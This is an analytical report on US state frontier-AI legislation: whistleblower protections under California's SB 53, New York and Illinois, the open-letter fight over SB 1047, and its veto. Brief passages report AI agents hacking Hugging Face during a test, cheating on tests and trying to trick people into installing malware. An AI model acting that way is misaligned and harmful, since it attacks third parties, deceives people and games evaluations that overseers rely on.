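A clause limited to risk staff protects the people whose reports are likely to be well informed, but it leaves out the engineers who train a model, run its servers or prepare its launch. These engineers can also see that something has gone wrong, and they may be the only ones who do when a company keeps its safety team out of a decision.

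#### Which reports count

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature approved protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". This protection also applied to models too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

SB 53 sets a higher bar. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, so the employee needs reasonable cause to expect harm large enough to meet the law's definition. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a danger to 49 people would fall short, as would one that might kill hundreds in separate incidents. An attack that a person directs a model to carry out would not count either, unless it involved expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A researcher with a worrying test result seldom knows how many people could be hurt, so the threshold may discourage the most useful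 early warnings.

In the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of SB 53, the whistleblower clause covers foundation models, not only frontier models, so a covered employee at a frontier developer can also report a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

#### Where reports go

SB 1047 protected employees who reported concerns to either of two state officials. SB 53 adds federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, which helps employees who would rather raise a concern inside the company first. It does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not cover members of Congress. For dangers that break no law, SB 53's list of recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. Neither bill protects employees who go to the press, even as the last resort that the letter's signatories wanted.

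SB 53 also bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. A company can no longer use an exit agreement to prevent a safety researcher from making such a report to the Attorney General, but SB 53 does not stop the company from asking her not to criticise it publicly.

#### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any who are accused. SB 1047 had much the same design but also required companies to keep the records for seven years.

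Anonymity may offer little protection in practice. If only a dozen people can use the channel, a manager can often guess who wrote a report, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company to identify the writer. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for the belief, so a sincere but poorly supported report could leave her unprotected.

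A drafter could close both gaps by forbidding attempts to identify the sender and protecting every good-faith use of the channel. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still credits SB 53 with recognising that workers need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights. Developers must either keep a notice on display at work or send employees one each year and have them acknowledge it.

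#### Burden of proof and remedies

Suppose a company fires a covered employee the month after she reports a danger, citing poor performance. Under SB 53, she must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her for legitimate reasons anyway. This standard is demanding, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the same rule in the state's general whistleblower law, so SB 53 mostly extends it to a new kind of report.

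According to FindLaw's copy of the section, a court can order temporary relief, such as giving a fired whistleblower her job back, once she shows reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The judge must consider whether the firing would deter her colleagues from speaking up, and the order stays in effect during an appeal. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

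SB 53's civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for failures such as breaking a safety framework or not reporting an incident. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the minimum to count as large, takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit for lost pay is a bigger deterrent, particularly when the worker was earning an AI researcher's salary.

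### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began with a whistleblower clause but no longer contains one. The version introduced on 5 March 2025, as published by the New York State Senate, protected employees who told the company or the Attorney General about an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm", whether or not the company had broken a law. The clause also covered corporate officers, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on that risk. A company that retaliated could owe each affected employee up to $10,000 per violation. The bill did not provide an anonymous reporting channel.

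Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* described the bill's whistleblower clause on 12 May 2025. The text that passed on 12 June, published by the New York State Senate, has no such section, so legislators probably removed it between those dates. Governor Hochul therefore did not remove it in her later negotiations.

Assembly member Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, explained the removal in MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, saying that New York's labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct.

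Bores was largely right. Section 740 of the Labor Law once protected only people who reported health-care fraud or actual violations that endangered the public. According to JD Supra, amendments that took effect in 2022 made it one of the broadest such laws in the country and extended it to independent contractors. It now protects a worker who reasonably believes that an employer's practice breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The Institute for Law & AI notes that serious harm to one person can be enough, whereas SB 53 requires a catastrophic risk.

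The deleted clause still had some advantages:

- It covered unpaid advisers. Section 740 generally covers people who work for pay, as the definition reprinted in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* shows.
- It let an employee go straight to the Attorney General. Section 740 normally requires a good-faith attempt to tell the employer first. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists exceptions, including a reasonable belief that a supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows about the problem and will not fix it.
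- It barred companies from preventing a disclosure in the first place, not just from punishing one.

Hochul had a second chance to include a whistleblower clause when she reworked the act on California's model. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) noted that the California law created whistleblower protections, but the amended New York text did not copy them. According to the New York State Senate's copy, the amended act preserves rights under other laws, so section 740 still applies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists the missing protections as a difference between the two states. This is accurate about the AI statutes but understates the protections New York workers already have.

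Illinois also has a strong general law, the Whistleblower Act, which since January 2025 has protected employees who report in good faith a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. SB 315's duties take effect in January 2027, and the Act will then also protect employees who report violations of them.

### An engineer reports a skipped test

An engineer at a large frontier developer maintains the servers that run its models and has no role in safety. In its published framework, the company promises to test for biological risk before every release. She learns from the server logs that the company released its latest model without running the test. She tells her manager and then the Attorney General, and the company fires her.

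In California she is probably not a covered employee, so SB 53's special clause does not help her. But the company broke the law by violating its own framework, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of law. SB 53 expressly preserves that right. She would also be protected if the company had published a false claim that the test took place.

If the framework had never promised the test, skipping it would probably have broken no law, and the engineer would then have no protection under either California provision. A colleague on the safety team who made the same report might be protected if she had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic risk. A contractor who found the logs would be unprotected even if the framework had promised the test, unless a court treated the contractor as an employee.

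SB 1047 would have protected the engineer's report to the Attorney General in the first situation, and in the second if she reasonably believed the risk was unreasonable. It would have covered her whatever her job was, but it might not have covered a contractor doing the same work, because it included contractors only if they worked on critical-harm risk.

The RAISE Act as introduced would have protected both her reports if she had reasonable cause to think the missing test left an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. The versions passed in June 2025 and amended in March 2026 do not protect her directly. From 1 January 2027, however, breaking a framework will violate New York law, so section 740 will protect her, and it should protect an individual contractor too. She has already told her manager, which satisfies the requirement to notify her employer first. If the framework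 never promised the test, she would need to show a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger. In Illinois, the Whistleblower Act would protect an employee on similar grounds, with good faith as the standard.

### Use since January 2026

SB 53's whistleblower clauses took effect on 1 January 2026, and there are no official figures yet on their use. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports every year. The reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests. The summary does not have to include complaints made only inside a company or reports from employees outside the covered group.

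Few companies were clearly subject to the clauses at first. In late January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers. By its count, OpenAI was the only large one, and so the only company known to need an anonymous reporting channel.

### Employers' objections

Employers can argue that they already have internal channels. OpenAI answered the 2024 letter by pointing to its anonymous integrity hotline. But a company can change or close a voluntary hotline, and employees who distrust its leadership have little reason to use it. SB 53 lets an employee report to either the company or the state.

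Secrecy is a more serious concern, because a report about a dangerous capability may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. SB 53 reduces this risk by protecting reports to officials and managers rather than to the public, and by directing officials to weigh these dangers before sharing a report. It does not require the Attorney General's office to have staff who can assess technical claims, although their expertise could affect both how securely a report is handled and whether anyone acts on it.

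Managers may also fear that a poor performer will file a report to become hard to fire. The burden of proof does make firing that employee riskier, especially if the company kept no record of the problems. But the employee must have had reasonable cause for the report and must show that it contributed to her dismissal. Even under a temporary court order, the company can discipline her for unrelated conduct.

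The objection to protecting reports of dangers that break no law is that almost any worry about AI could be called a danger. California responded by setting a high casualty threshold and covering only a narrow group of employees. Since 2022, New York has applied a broader test across industries, which requires the danger to be "substantial and specific" but sets no casualty threshold. In a state whose general whistleblower law resembles New York's, a drafter may need to add only a reporting channel and a ban on contracts that restrict reporting. In a state whose general law resembles California's, a bill that doesn't protect reports of lawful dangers would leave most of the gap in protection open.

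## Scientists' public letters for and against the state bills

In the summer of 2024, a year after testifying to the U.S. Senate, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell publicly supported California's SB 1047, which had passed the state Senate in May and was before the Assembly. Other leading computer scientists wrote against it, and both sides kept publishing open letters and opinion articles until Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

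The bill changed while the scientists were arguing about it. In early August it still required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, and it created a state office called the Frontier Model Division. An Assembly committee amended it heavily on 15 August, and the version that passed required reasonable care and replaced the division with a board. Some complaints that were accurate in May were out of date by the time politicians repeated them in August.

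### The four professors' letter

On 7 August 2024 Bengio and Russell wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses, together with Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner at the University of Toronto, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. They shared the text first with TIME. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". They argued that the bill was light because developers would need no licence or permission to train or release a model, would assess their own risks, and would not be strictly liable (responsible however careful they had been) if a catastrophe occurred.

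In 2023 Bengio asked Congress for licences, and Russell endorsed them. A year later both recommended SB 1047, partly because it did not require licences. That was politically sensible, but it makes the letter poor evidence that they thought the bill would be enough.

The professors warned that people could use AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and that AI agents acting without human direction would add to the danger. They thought some catastrophic risks might emerge "within years, rather than decades". Investors had dismissed such scenarios as science fiction, and the professors replied that a company that believed this should not mind being held accountable. However, a company can think a disaster very unlikely and still object to paying for tests, audits and lawyers.

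They also rejected the claim that the bill would drive companies away. It covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, Europe and China had stricter rules, and moving the head office would not exempt a company that still did business in California.

The professors said they would have preferred strong federal rules. But Congress was gridlocked, and the Supreme Court had just ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. That left agencies less room to apply old law to AI, so the professors argued that state laws had "an indispensable role to play". They were right about the gridlock, as Congress has still passed no binding safety law for frontier models.

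They were less precise about timing, predicting that dropping the bill's basic measures would look like a mistake within a year, once more capable systems arrived. If the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 proved them right, it did so nearly two years later.

### Academics and AI company staff write to Newsom

By the end of August the legislature had passed the bill, and supporters were writing to Governor Newsom. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu and colleagues, 2024) urged him to sign it. The published copy has 81 signatories, of whom 29 list themselves as professors and 37 as doctoral students. Several of the professors teach law or philosophy. Gary Marcus, who had testified to the US Senate in 2023, also signed, as did David Evan Harris, who testified there on 17 September 2024. The signatories said they had "differing views about the bill and the risks it would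 address".

On 9 September, current and former employees of AI companies published a statement supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* counted around 120 signatories. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 and cited a San Francisco Standard tally of 37 who still worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The other 76 had left their companies or worked for firms that did not oppose it. The signatories included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI.

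The employees told Newsom that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models can cause severe harm. Their statement carries some weight because they worked at the companies, though it included no test results. The 37 also took a risk that the bill would not have removed, because its whistleblower clause protected reports to state officials but not public letters.

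Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), the former OpenAI employees who had spoken out about its exit agreements, had already, on 23 August, attacked the company's opposition to the bill. They accused OpenAI of choosing to "fearmonger and offer excuses" and contrasted it with Anthropic, which had asked for changes and then judged the bill probably beneficial on balance.

### The scientists and legislators against the bill

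The best-known opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, published in Fortune on 6 August, argued that SB 1047 would punish developers, cripple open-source software and starve university research. TIME reported that Li's start-up had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had set up a website against the bill. Bengio (2024) replied in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, published in Fortune on 15 August with a note that Senator Wiener's office had facilitated it. Both articles belonged to organised campaigns or had ties to them, though that does not make either argument wrong.

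Researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement against the bill. According to CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, they criticized its "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits" and worried that companies would release fewer open models for them to study.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which build or distribute open AI software, sent a milder letter (Mozilla, 2024). They supported the bill's plan for public computing power and asked Wiener for clearer definitions and for duties that match what each developer can control. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, had opposed the bill outright since May.

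Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August to call for the bill to be set aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She and seven other House Democrats from California asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again four days later to say that the amendments had not changed their minds.

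A final letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (Stoica, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), gathered signatures until at least mid-September. It has 228 entries, although four people appear twice. Nine signatories list themselves as professors, among them Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley and Yann LeCun of New York University, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. Most of the rest were founders, investors and engineers. Anyone could sign this letter or the academics' letter for the bill through an online form, so neither total measures opinion among AI researchers.

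| Date in 2024 | Signatories | Request |
|---|---|---|
| May | AI Alliance | Drop or rewrite the bill |
| 6 August | Fei-Fei Li | Write a different law |
| 7 August | Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell | Pass it |
| 7 August | Zoe Lofgren | Set it aside for study |
| Early August | Researchers at California universities | Reject it |
| 8 August | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Change it |
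| 15 August | Bengio, replying to Li | Pass it |
| 15 August | Eight House Democrats | Veto it |
| 23 August | Saunders and Kokotajlo | Pass it |
| Early September | 81 academics | Sign it |
| 9 September | At least 113 current and former AI company staff | Sign it |
| Mid-September | 228 entries, mostly from industry | Veto it |

### The shutdown rule and open models

Li wrote that every model above the threshold would need a "kill switch", and that developers would be more hesitant to build on downloaded software if its maker could delete it. Lofgren went further a day later and wrote that no entrepreneur would want to build a product around a model that its developer could switch off. The complaint was already out of date, because the bill, as TIME reported, exempted developers from the shutdown rule once a model had left their control. Wiener made this point to Lofgren on 11 August in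 *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), and Marcus made it to Li in an open letter.

The AI Alliance had made a stronger argument in May. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* objected to a duty to shut down all derivative models, which developers can't do once other people have downloaded a model. It asked that developers' duties cover only what they control. The shutdown rule later included that limit, and Wiener said he had made several substantial changes in response to the open-source community.

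The opponents had a better argument about the supply of open models. Small companies and university labs rarely train large models and instead use those that big companies give away. Lofgren reasoned that a company liable for what strangers did with its model would stop giving it away. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor, told Newsom that this would also hurt safety research, because researchers need models they can inspect.

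Supporters did not really deny that some companies might withhold models. The 81 academics, many of whom used open models every day, wrote that a company should hesitate to release a dangerous one because it "can never be taken back". Bengio gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse imagery, against its developer's terms, and that nobody could recall. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about how soon an open model would be dangerous enough to withhold. Lofgren cited a July 2024 federal report that recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them yet.

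No later event has settled how barring releases would have affected open models. SB 53 does not bar any release, so it provides no evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which had signed the Mozilla letter, ran on OpenAI's models in OpenAI's own tests, and the failure had nothing to do with open weights.

### Liability for other people's misuse

Li also objected that the bill made the original developer liable when somebody else misused a model, although no developer can foresee every use. Mozilla and its co-signatories compared this to holding the maker of a word processor liable for a ransom note written with it. Marcus answered that the bill required only reasonable safeguards against a few extreme harms. According to the 81 academics, a developer whose model was above both thresholds would owe damages only if it had failed to take reasonable care and the model had led to a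 critical harm. By their reading, the harm also had to be one that nobody could have caused with a search engine, a weaker model or public information.

The bill covered only critical harms, which would not include a ransom note, so Li and Mozilla overstated its reach. But their letters also concerned the earlier "reasonable assurance" standard, which Mozilla fairly called open-ended.

The academics overstated the opposite case, arguing that liability could stop a release only if the developer itself thought the risk too high. A developer might be confident in its model and still fear that a jury, looking back after a disaster, would disagree. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued in a comment on the veto letter that companies guessing at a court's standard would copy each other, and safety methods would stop improving. The academics expected liability to encourage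 better methods. Nobody has tested either prediction, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act as amended contain no duty of reasonable care.

Many opponents wanted the state to regulate uses of AI rather than the development of models. Stanford professor Surya Ganguli and the AI Alliance both asked Newsom for this. Academics on the other side replied that when a criminal uses a model to do massive damage, it is hard to say what the "application" is. A rule about uses would be even harder to apply to the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer or product was involved.

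### Whether the science was ready and the risks were real

Lofgren's main objection was that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", so the bill relied on standards nobody had written. She and Eshoo later cited a paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, which they said had debunked claims that language models suddenly acquire new abilities. In reply to her first letter, Wiener wrote that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a draft guide in July and that developers at a summit in Seoul had promised to run safety tests. He argued that legislators would never legislate if they waited for complete clarity.

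Both sides were partly right. Companies can run tests, as the employees told Newsom, but no test can yet show that a model is safe. This was a bigger problem for a "reasonable assurance" standard than for a "reasonable care" standard, which does not require proof of safety.

Lofgren, Li and others also complained that the bill pursued hypothetical dangers and ignored real ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener listed nine other California bills on those subjects and explained that the legislature, unlike Congress, usually considers such proposals one at a time. His reply settles the complaint about neglect, but in 2024 the question of whether the large dangers were real was harder to answer. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, pointed out that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties.

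The warning about autonomous agents has held up best. On 3 September 2026 the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws cited reports of agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malware, and called this "a warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). But the Hugging Face intrusion did far less harm than the kind SB 1047 addressed. It shows that developers can lose control of agents, but not that AI will help someone build a biological weapon.

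### Start-ups, universities and companies leaving

Li admitted that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but she feared that they would cross it if public investment in AI grew. Mozilla expected start-ups and universities to reach the computation threshold soon as computing advanced. The $100 million condition would have had the opposite effect, exempting more models as training got cheaper. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, signed by think tanks, called this unfair because a company could train an equivalent model six months later for less money and escape the law.

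Lofgren and Eshoo warned that if only a few large companies have to comply, those companies may come to influence the regulator and use it to protect their position. The professors' point that small firms were exempt does not address this risk.

There was a little evidence that rules could drive companies away. Lofgren noted that Meta had withheld an advanced model from Europe because of the rules there. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote under the veto letter that his company had begun moving its offices out of California. The professors and Wiener had argued that a company that moved would still be subject to the law while it did business in the state. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, saying it would slow innovation, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. SB 53 was far lighter than SB 1047, so OpenAI's change of position is weak evidence of how much harm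 the 2024 bill would have done.

### Whether the state should wait for Congress

Lofgren and Eshoo accepted that California sometimes has to lead, and they had defended its privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption. But they thought the state should defer to Washington on AI, because the technology crosses borders and only the federal government can negotiate with other countries. They added that Californians could still download a model published in another state.

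Wiener had already told Lofgren on 11 August that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, replied to the eight House Democrats in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi wrote on its behalf that members of a gridlocked Congress were trying to obstruct a state.

After the veto, Lofgren said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". That Congress ended three months later without passing a binding safety law. Her argument about downloads is stronger, because a state cannot keep out an open model published elsewhere, although it can penalise a developer that does business there.

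### Letters in 2025: SB 813 and SB 53

All four people who wrote the August 2024 letter signed another to California lawmakers on 17 April 2025. It supported SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that took a very different approach. Under the bill, the Attorney General would accredit independent bodies made up of experts, civil society groups and industry leaders to write safety standards. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would gain some protection under state law. Fathom (2025), the nonprofit that published the letter, was co-sponsoring the bill.

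The letter had 21 signatories, seven of whom had also signed the academics' letter for SB 1047. In 2024 those seven had told Newsom that liability would make developers careful and that precautions should not be optional, but now they supported a voluntary scheme that would reduce liability for companies that joined. A supporter could answer that companies would get the protection only by meeting an outside standard, whereas SB 1047 had left developers to write their own. The signatories also noted that they might disagree on other policies.

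Compromise widened the coalition. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that the less ambitious bills of 2025 were winning over some opponents of SB 1047. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation and Gregory Allen of CSIS signed a public letter alongside Hinton and Bengio.

For SB 53, the advocacy group Encode, formerly Encode Justice, circulated a coalition letter dated 24 September 2025, five days before Newsom signed. Encode (2025) relied on the report by experts Newsom had commissioned after the veto, which made the letter much easier to write than those of 2024. It quoted the report's suggestion that whistleblower protection might cover more than breaches of law, and noted that SB 53 protected whistleblowers who reported catastrophic risk. It also warned against repeating the experience of social media, which had gone unregulated for over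 a decade.

### Polls

On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors announced that 77% of California voters supported it. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, includes the figure in a list of supporters but doesn't give the sample size or the question asked. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, also ran three polls of Californians, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. TIME wrote in August that polls suggested majority support.

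These poll numbers should carry little weight without the wording of the questions. Few respondents can have known the bill, so most were probably judging the pollster's description of it. A question about "safety tests for AI models costing over $100 million" will get more support than one about new penalties and start-ups leaving the state. At most, the polls suggest that Californians liked the idea of safety rules. They don't show whether voters preferred reasonable care to a duty to publish. A campaign that wants its poll to persuade a sceptical governor should publish the full wording, sample, dates and sponsor with the result.

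### What the letters changed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite the letters supporting it, 20 days after the employees' statement. There is little sign that the letters won votes in the legislature. Wiener wrote on 11 August that the bill had already passed five committees and a floor vote by wide margins. The sponsors' final tally of more than 70 academics and 120 employees counted some people twice, including Hinton, who had signed both letters.

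There is more evidence that opponents' letters had an effect. Besides the change to the shutdown rule, Lofgren's letter gave other Democrats a technical authority to cite. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi referred to it when she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and Fortune (2024) described her and the other House members as siding with Li. After the veto, Newsom chose Li to help lead the group advising him on a new law. Her article may have persuaded him, or he may have wanted a well-known critic to make the next bill easier to defend.

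Companies and investors were lobbying Newsom at the same time. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute and had signed the academics' letter, blamed the veto on "furious lobbying" in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024). Newsom opened his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The bill's sponsors used almost the same figure that day to argue that the veto was a setback for the whole world.

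The letters are most useful to someone drafting a new bill where opponents agreed with supporters. The four professors strongly endorsed SB 1047's whistleblower protections, and Lofgren, who opposed the bill, supported those protections the same week. She and Eshoo also praised the public reporting requirements added in August. SB 53 kept a version of both provisions and dropped the duty of reasonable care that the two sides had disputed.

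## From veto to signature in California and New York

Legislators in California and New York each passed a bill barring unreasonably risky AI releases, but neither governor accepted the bill as written. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed a lighter bill a year later. Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators had agreed to replace most of its text with text from California's law.

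### SB 1047 in the legislature

The California Senate first passed SB 1047 in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis from the following month. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Senator Scott Wiener's office lists the bill's three outside sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

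Legislators spent little time on the bill in open session. The CalMatters page *SB 1047* lists four minutes of discussion on the Senate floor in May, 15 minutes in the Assembly in August and two minutes when the bill returned to the Senate. The main bargaining took place over the summer, between Wiener and the people who wanted changes.

Anthropic made the most detailed request, in a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It did not support the bill but would if the legislature made a long list of amendments. Anthropic (2024) wanted the state to require any company that spent over $100 million training a model to publish a safety protocol, but to let the company decide what the protocol contained. Before any harm occurred, the state would be able to act only if a company had no protocol, ignored it, lied about it or created an imminent catastrophic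 risk. After a catastrophe, a developer whose poor protocol had contributed to the damage would be partly liable, even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing a safety policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. From this, the company concluded that a regulator with no experience of building such models could easily require the wrong things. The problem was real, though Anthropic obviously had an interest in writing its own rules. The weakness in its plan was that it relied on liability after the event. A catastrophe could cost far more than a company is worth, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking losses it could never pay.

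Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsoring groups, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the changes responded to industry, academics and open-source developers. Start-ups had objected to a rule on uniform pricing, for example, and open-source developers gained a fixed threshold of $10 million, below which fine-tuning a model created no duties. Even so, many of the amendments closely match Anthropic's letter, and SB 53 later included some requests that Wiener had refused in 2024.

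| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Let companies decide what their safety rules contain | Refused: the rules had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Granted |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Granted, with some of its work moved to an existing agency overseen by a board | No division and no board |
| Consider the quality of a company's rules when judging its liability for a catastrophe | Granted | No new liability |
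| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | Refused | Granted |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or broken safety rules | Refused | Refused |
| Remove whistleblower duties concerning contractors | Duties reduced | Contractors left out |
| Drop the customer checks required of large computing providers | Refused | Dropped |
| Drop uniform pricing for computing and models | Granted | Not included |

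The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill but made the Assembly more likely to pass it. The amendments also partly persuaded Anthropic, which decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous to us" (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported the bill (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024). OpenAI remained opposed.

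The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 49 votes to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The Senate agreed to the amended version the next day by 29 to 9. Between May and August, the bill became milder but lost three yes votes in the Senate and gained eight no votes. Companies, investors and members of Congress campaigned against it during those months.

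Overriding Newsom's veto would have taken two-thirds of the members of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 had enough votes in the Senate but was five short in the Assembly. Wiener would have had to find more support than he had at his peak, even if legislators had been willing to override a governor for the first time in decades.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline, but in his veto message Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also rejected leaving the subject to Washington, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" while Congress did nothing.

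His main objection was that the bill sorted models by size and covered only the most expensive ones. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom was right that the bill left out smaller models, but that is a reason to cover more models. His veto did nothing to regulate small models and left large ones unregulated too. The gap would count against the bill only if partial coverage did harm, perhaps by making people careless about the models left out. He suggested this but gave no evidence.

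Newsom also complained that the bill covered too much because it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. A rule based on use makes sense for software that screens job applicants, because the developer knows what the software is for. But a general-purpose model has many uses. A restaurant might use it to draft a menu while another customer asks it for help with a cyberattack, and the developer has to test the model before knowing who its customers will be. SB 1047 would have put duties on the developer and none on the restaurant.

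A rule based on use would probably not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion either, because the intrusion happened during testing. This one case does not show that small models are safe.

Newsom's other complaint was that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and to risk studies by his own agencies. This objection is harder to answer, since the bill set its thresholds without much evidence about where danger begins. It is also hard to satisfy, because a governor can always ask for more analysis of a technology that changes every few months, and Newsom did not say how much would be enough.

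Supporters thought Newsom had misread the bill. The newsletter thezvi replied to his veto message line by line and described the bill's requirements as mostly having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That understates SB 1047, which also required reasonable care and barred unreasonably risky releases, but it is a fairly accurate description of SB 53, which Newsom signed.

Newsom probably accepted a size threshold in SB 53 because the duties attached to it were light. The bill keeps SB 1047's computation threshold and leaves out specialised models altogether, so if regulation by size had been his decisive objection, he would have had more reason to veto SB 53 than SB 1047. He may also have changed his mind about thresholds, but the experts he appointed gave him little reason to.

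### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

Along with the veto, Newsom announced a study of the risks and capabilities of leading models. He assigned it to Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had written against SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released its final report on 17 June. The lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment.

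The people involved came from both sides of the fight over SB 1047. Joseph Gonzalez, a senior adviser, had signed the letter asking for a veto. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had backed the bill, and Ion Stoica, who had opposed it. The reviewers did not necessarily endorse the draft, but neither side could easily dismiss the result as the other's work.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which the state relies on what companies know about their own models but makes them publish it and lets outsiders check it. The idea came partly from the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research into their products, and energy companies, which had internal evidence of climate risk that was missing from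 the public debate. The report added that AI companies may not have the same motives.

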